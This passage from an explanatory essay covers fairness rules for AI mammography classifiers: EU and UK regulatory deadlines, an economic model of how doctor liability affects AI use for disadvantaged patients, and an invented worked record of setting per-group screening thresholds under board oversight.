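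These duties don't yet bind high-risk systems, because the EU postponed them in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act have until 2 December 2027, and others until August 2028. The later date should apply to a mammography classifier, which normally counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device rather than because of Annex III. Similarly, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. Until then, developers must still satisfy the EU's medical device law, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance but sets no minimum for each group.

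In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices. According to Banja and colleagues, its policy requires sellers to show that their training and validation data adequately represent the patients in the area the buyer serves. The national screening committee advises on whether and how to screen, and can consider capacity, as it did when choosing the threshold for bowel cancer tests. Neither body has a general rule that sets a maximum gap in error rates between groups or a minimum sensitivity for every group.

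A single numerical standard for all devices would make little sense, because a sensitivity of 80% might be excellent for one cancer and poor for another. But without a standard for each use, hospitals won't know in advance whether their efforts will count as "reasonable", or patients what to expect.

### Could liability make things worse?

Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, use an economic model to study rules like § 92.210. They find that making doctors liable for biased advice can reduce the use of AI for the patients the rule is supposed to protect. Their model makes these assumptions:

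- A patient needs one of two treatments. The right one brings a benefit b and the wrong one brings nothing.
- Before using AI, the doctor has some idea which treatment is right. How sure the doctor is varies from patient to patient, in the same way in both groups.
- The AI gives the right answer with probability ρ, which can differ between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The doctor knows both figures.
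- Each use costs the patient c, in money or worry, and earns the doctor r. The doctor gives weight θ to personal gains and losses relative to the patient's interests.
- If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the doctor follows wrong advice about one of its members, the doctor bears a cost ℓ. If accuracy is exactly equal, there is no such cost.
- The company earns a fee for each use, and improving accuracy costs it more for the disadvantaged group.

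The doctor consults the AI only when unsure enough for the advice to be worth having. The share of patients for whom that is true is

2ρ − 1 − 2(c − θr)/b − 2(1 − ρ)θℓ/b

The last term applies only to disadvantaged patients, and only when the AI is less accurate for them. Suppose the AI is right for 90% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged patients, each use costs the patient a tenth of b, and the doctor earns nothing from it. Without liability, the doctor uses the AI for 60% of advantaged and 40% of disadvantaged patients. If θℓ is half of b, use for disadvantaged patients falls to 20%, and those who lose access are patients the AI would have helped.

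The company then loses fees, which gives it a reason to improve. If it raises accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 85%, use for that group recovers to 35%. If liability is high enough, the company prefers to offer equal accuracy, which removes the doctor's legal risk. So over a certain range of fees, use for disadvantaged patients first falls and then rises as liability increases, which means a small penalty can leave them with less access than either no penalty or a large one.

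Luan and colleagues also consider a law that requires equal accuracy. Because improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, the company complies mainly by lowering accuracy for the other group. For some fees, both groups end up worse off. The table gives an example with invented numbers and no liability. Each use costs the patient a fifth of b, and the last column shows the benefit after that cost, on a scale where 100 means everyone gets the right treatment at no cost.

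| | AI accuracy | Patients for whom the doctor uses AI | Net benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group, company's own design | 75% | 40% | 73.00 |
| Disadvantaged group, company's own design | 67% | 23% | 72.86 |
| Either group, equal accuracy | 70% | 30% | 72.75 |
| Either group, no AI | – | 0% | 75.00 |

Both groups lose from the requirement, but both would be even better off without AI. At this cost, the AI has to be right more than 70% of the time to help even a patient whose doctor has no idea which treatment to choose. At 67% it helps nobody in the disadvantaged group, and doctors use it on them only because they earn money from it. Equal accuracy leads doctors to use it more often, still without helping anyone. Without liability, the formulas imply that an equal-accuracy law can harm the disadvantaged group only by increasing the use of a tool that was not worth using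 on them. The remedy would be to change how doctors are paid. Luan and colleagues recommend combining liability with changes to payment or monitoring, and find that disadvantaged patients gain from the law if using AI costs the doctor something.

In mammography, a fee can affect who gets an AI reading, whatever the AI's error rates. In 2023 RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, launched an optional AI reading that cost women $60 out of pocket. It later cut the fee to $40.

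The warning about small penalties is plausible, but Luan and colleagues offer no data on how doctors have responded to the rule. Real doctors seldom know how accurate a tool is for each group, and in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues they often followed biased predictions. A screening programme usually runs its classifier on every mammogram, so a radiologist can't avoid it for one group of women. Section 92.210 also requires only reasonable efforts, so a hospital that finds a gap and reduces it may avoid penalties even if some of the gap remains, which weakens the incentive to stop using the tool.

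### A written decision for one mammography model

No regulator supplies the numbers, so a screening programme has to choose its own and should be able to explain them later. The invented record below uses the 100,000 women from the worked example, where the classifier separates sick from healthy women less well in group 2. Suppose group 2 is women with dense breasts. Radiologists can see density on the mammogram, so nobody has to ask about race, and separate thresholds for density don't raise the legal questions that racial thresholds would in the United States.

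The programme keeps group 1's threshold at 1.28, which finds 76% of that group's cancers, and considers four thresholds for group 2.

| Group 2's threshold | Sensitivity in group 2 | Cancers found in both groups | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (same score as group 1) | 59% | 729 | 10,656 |
| 1.12 (same risk as group 1) | 65% | 741 | 11,284 |
| 1.03 | 68% | 748 | 11,690 |
| 0.78 (same sensitivity as group 1) | 76% | 764 | 13,016 |

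It chooses 1.03 and records why.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Breast cancer found at screening or within two years afterwards |
| Harms weighed | One cancer detected in time is worth 57 needless recalls, in either group |
| Minimum sensitivity | What radiologists achieve without the classifier: 72% in group 1 and 60% in group 2 |
| Test results | 76% of 800 cancers in group 1 and 68% of 200 in group 2 |
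| Thresholds | 1.28 in group 1 and 1.03 in group 2 |
| Recall capacity | 12,000 appointments a year, of which the programme expects to use 11,690 |
| Approval | The programme's board, including the lead radiologist, a statistician and two women with dense breasts. The developer vouches for the test results but has no vote |
| Next full review | After two years, or earlier if a trigger below occurs |

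A threshold of 1.12 would be best for group 2 under the board's weighting of harms. Lowering it to 1.03 finds about 7 more cancers but causes about 400 more false alarms, or roughly 60 for each extra cancer instead of the accepted 57. The board accepts this small loss because the test included only 200 cancers in group 2. The classifier has to find about 68% of them for the board to be 95% confident that it will find at least 60% of the next 200. Equal sensitivity would require about 1,000 more appointments than the clinics have, and each additional cancer beyond those found at 1.03 would bring nearly 80 more false alarms.

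A woman with dense breasts could object that the lower minimum for her group makes today's inequality part of the standard. The board can reply that no available threshold reaches 72% in group 2 with current capacity. That limit is a reason to request more appointments or another kind of scan for these women, and the record should include the request and the date by which the board expects an answer.

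Because some missed cancers take two years to appear, the programme will not know its true sensitivity until then and needs earlier warning signs. The classifier should flag about 11% of women in group 1 and 16% in group 2, and the board reviews the thresholds if either figure moves by more than 2 percentage points over a month. A new type of X-ray machine, a software update, longer waits for follow-up or a fall in attendance in either group also triggers a review. The lead radiologist can switch the classifier off without waiting for the board. If the classifier is found to detect fewer than 60% of the cancers in group 2, radiologists read those women's mammograms without it until a new version passes the same test.
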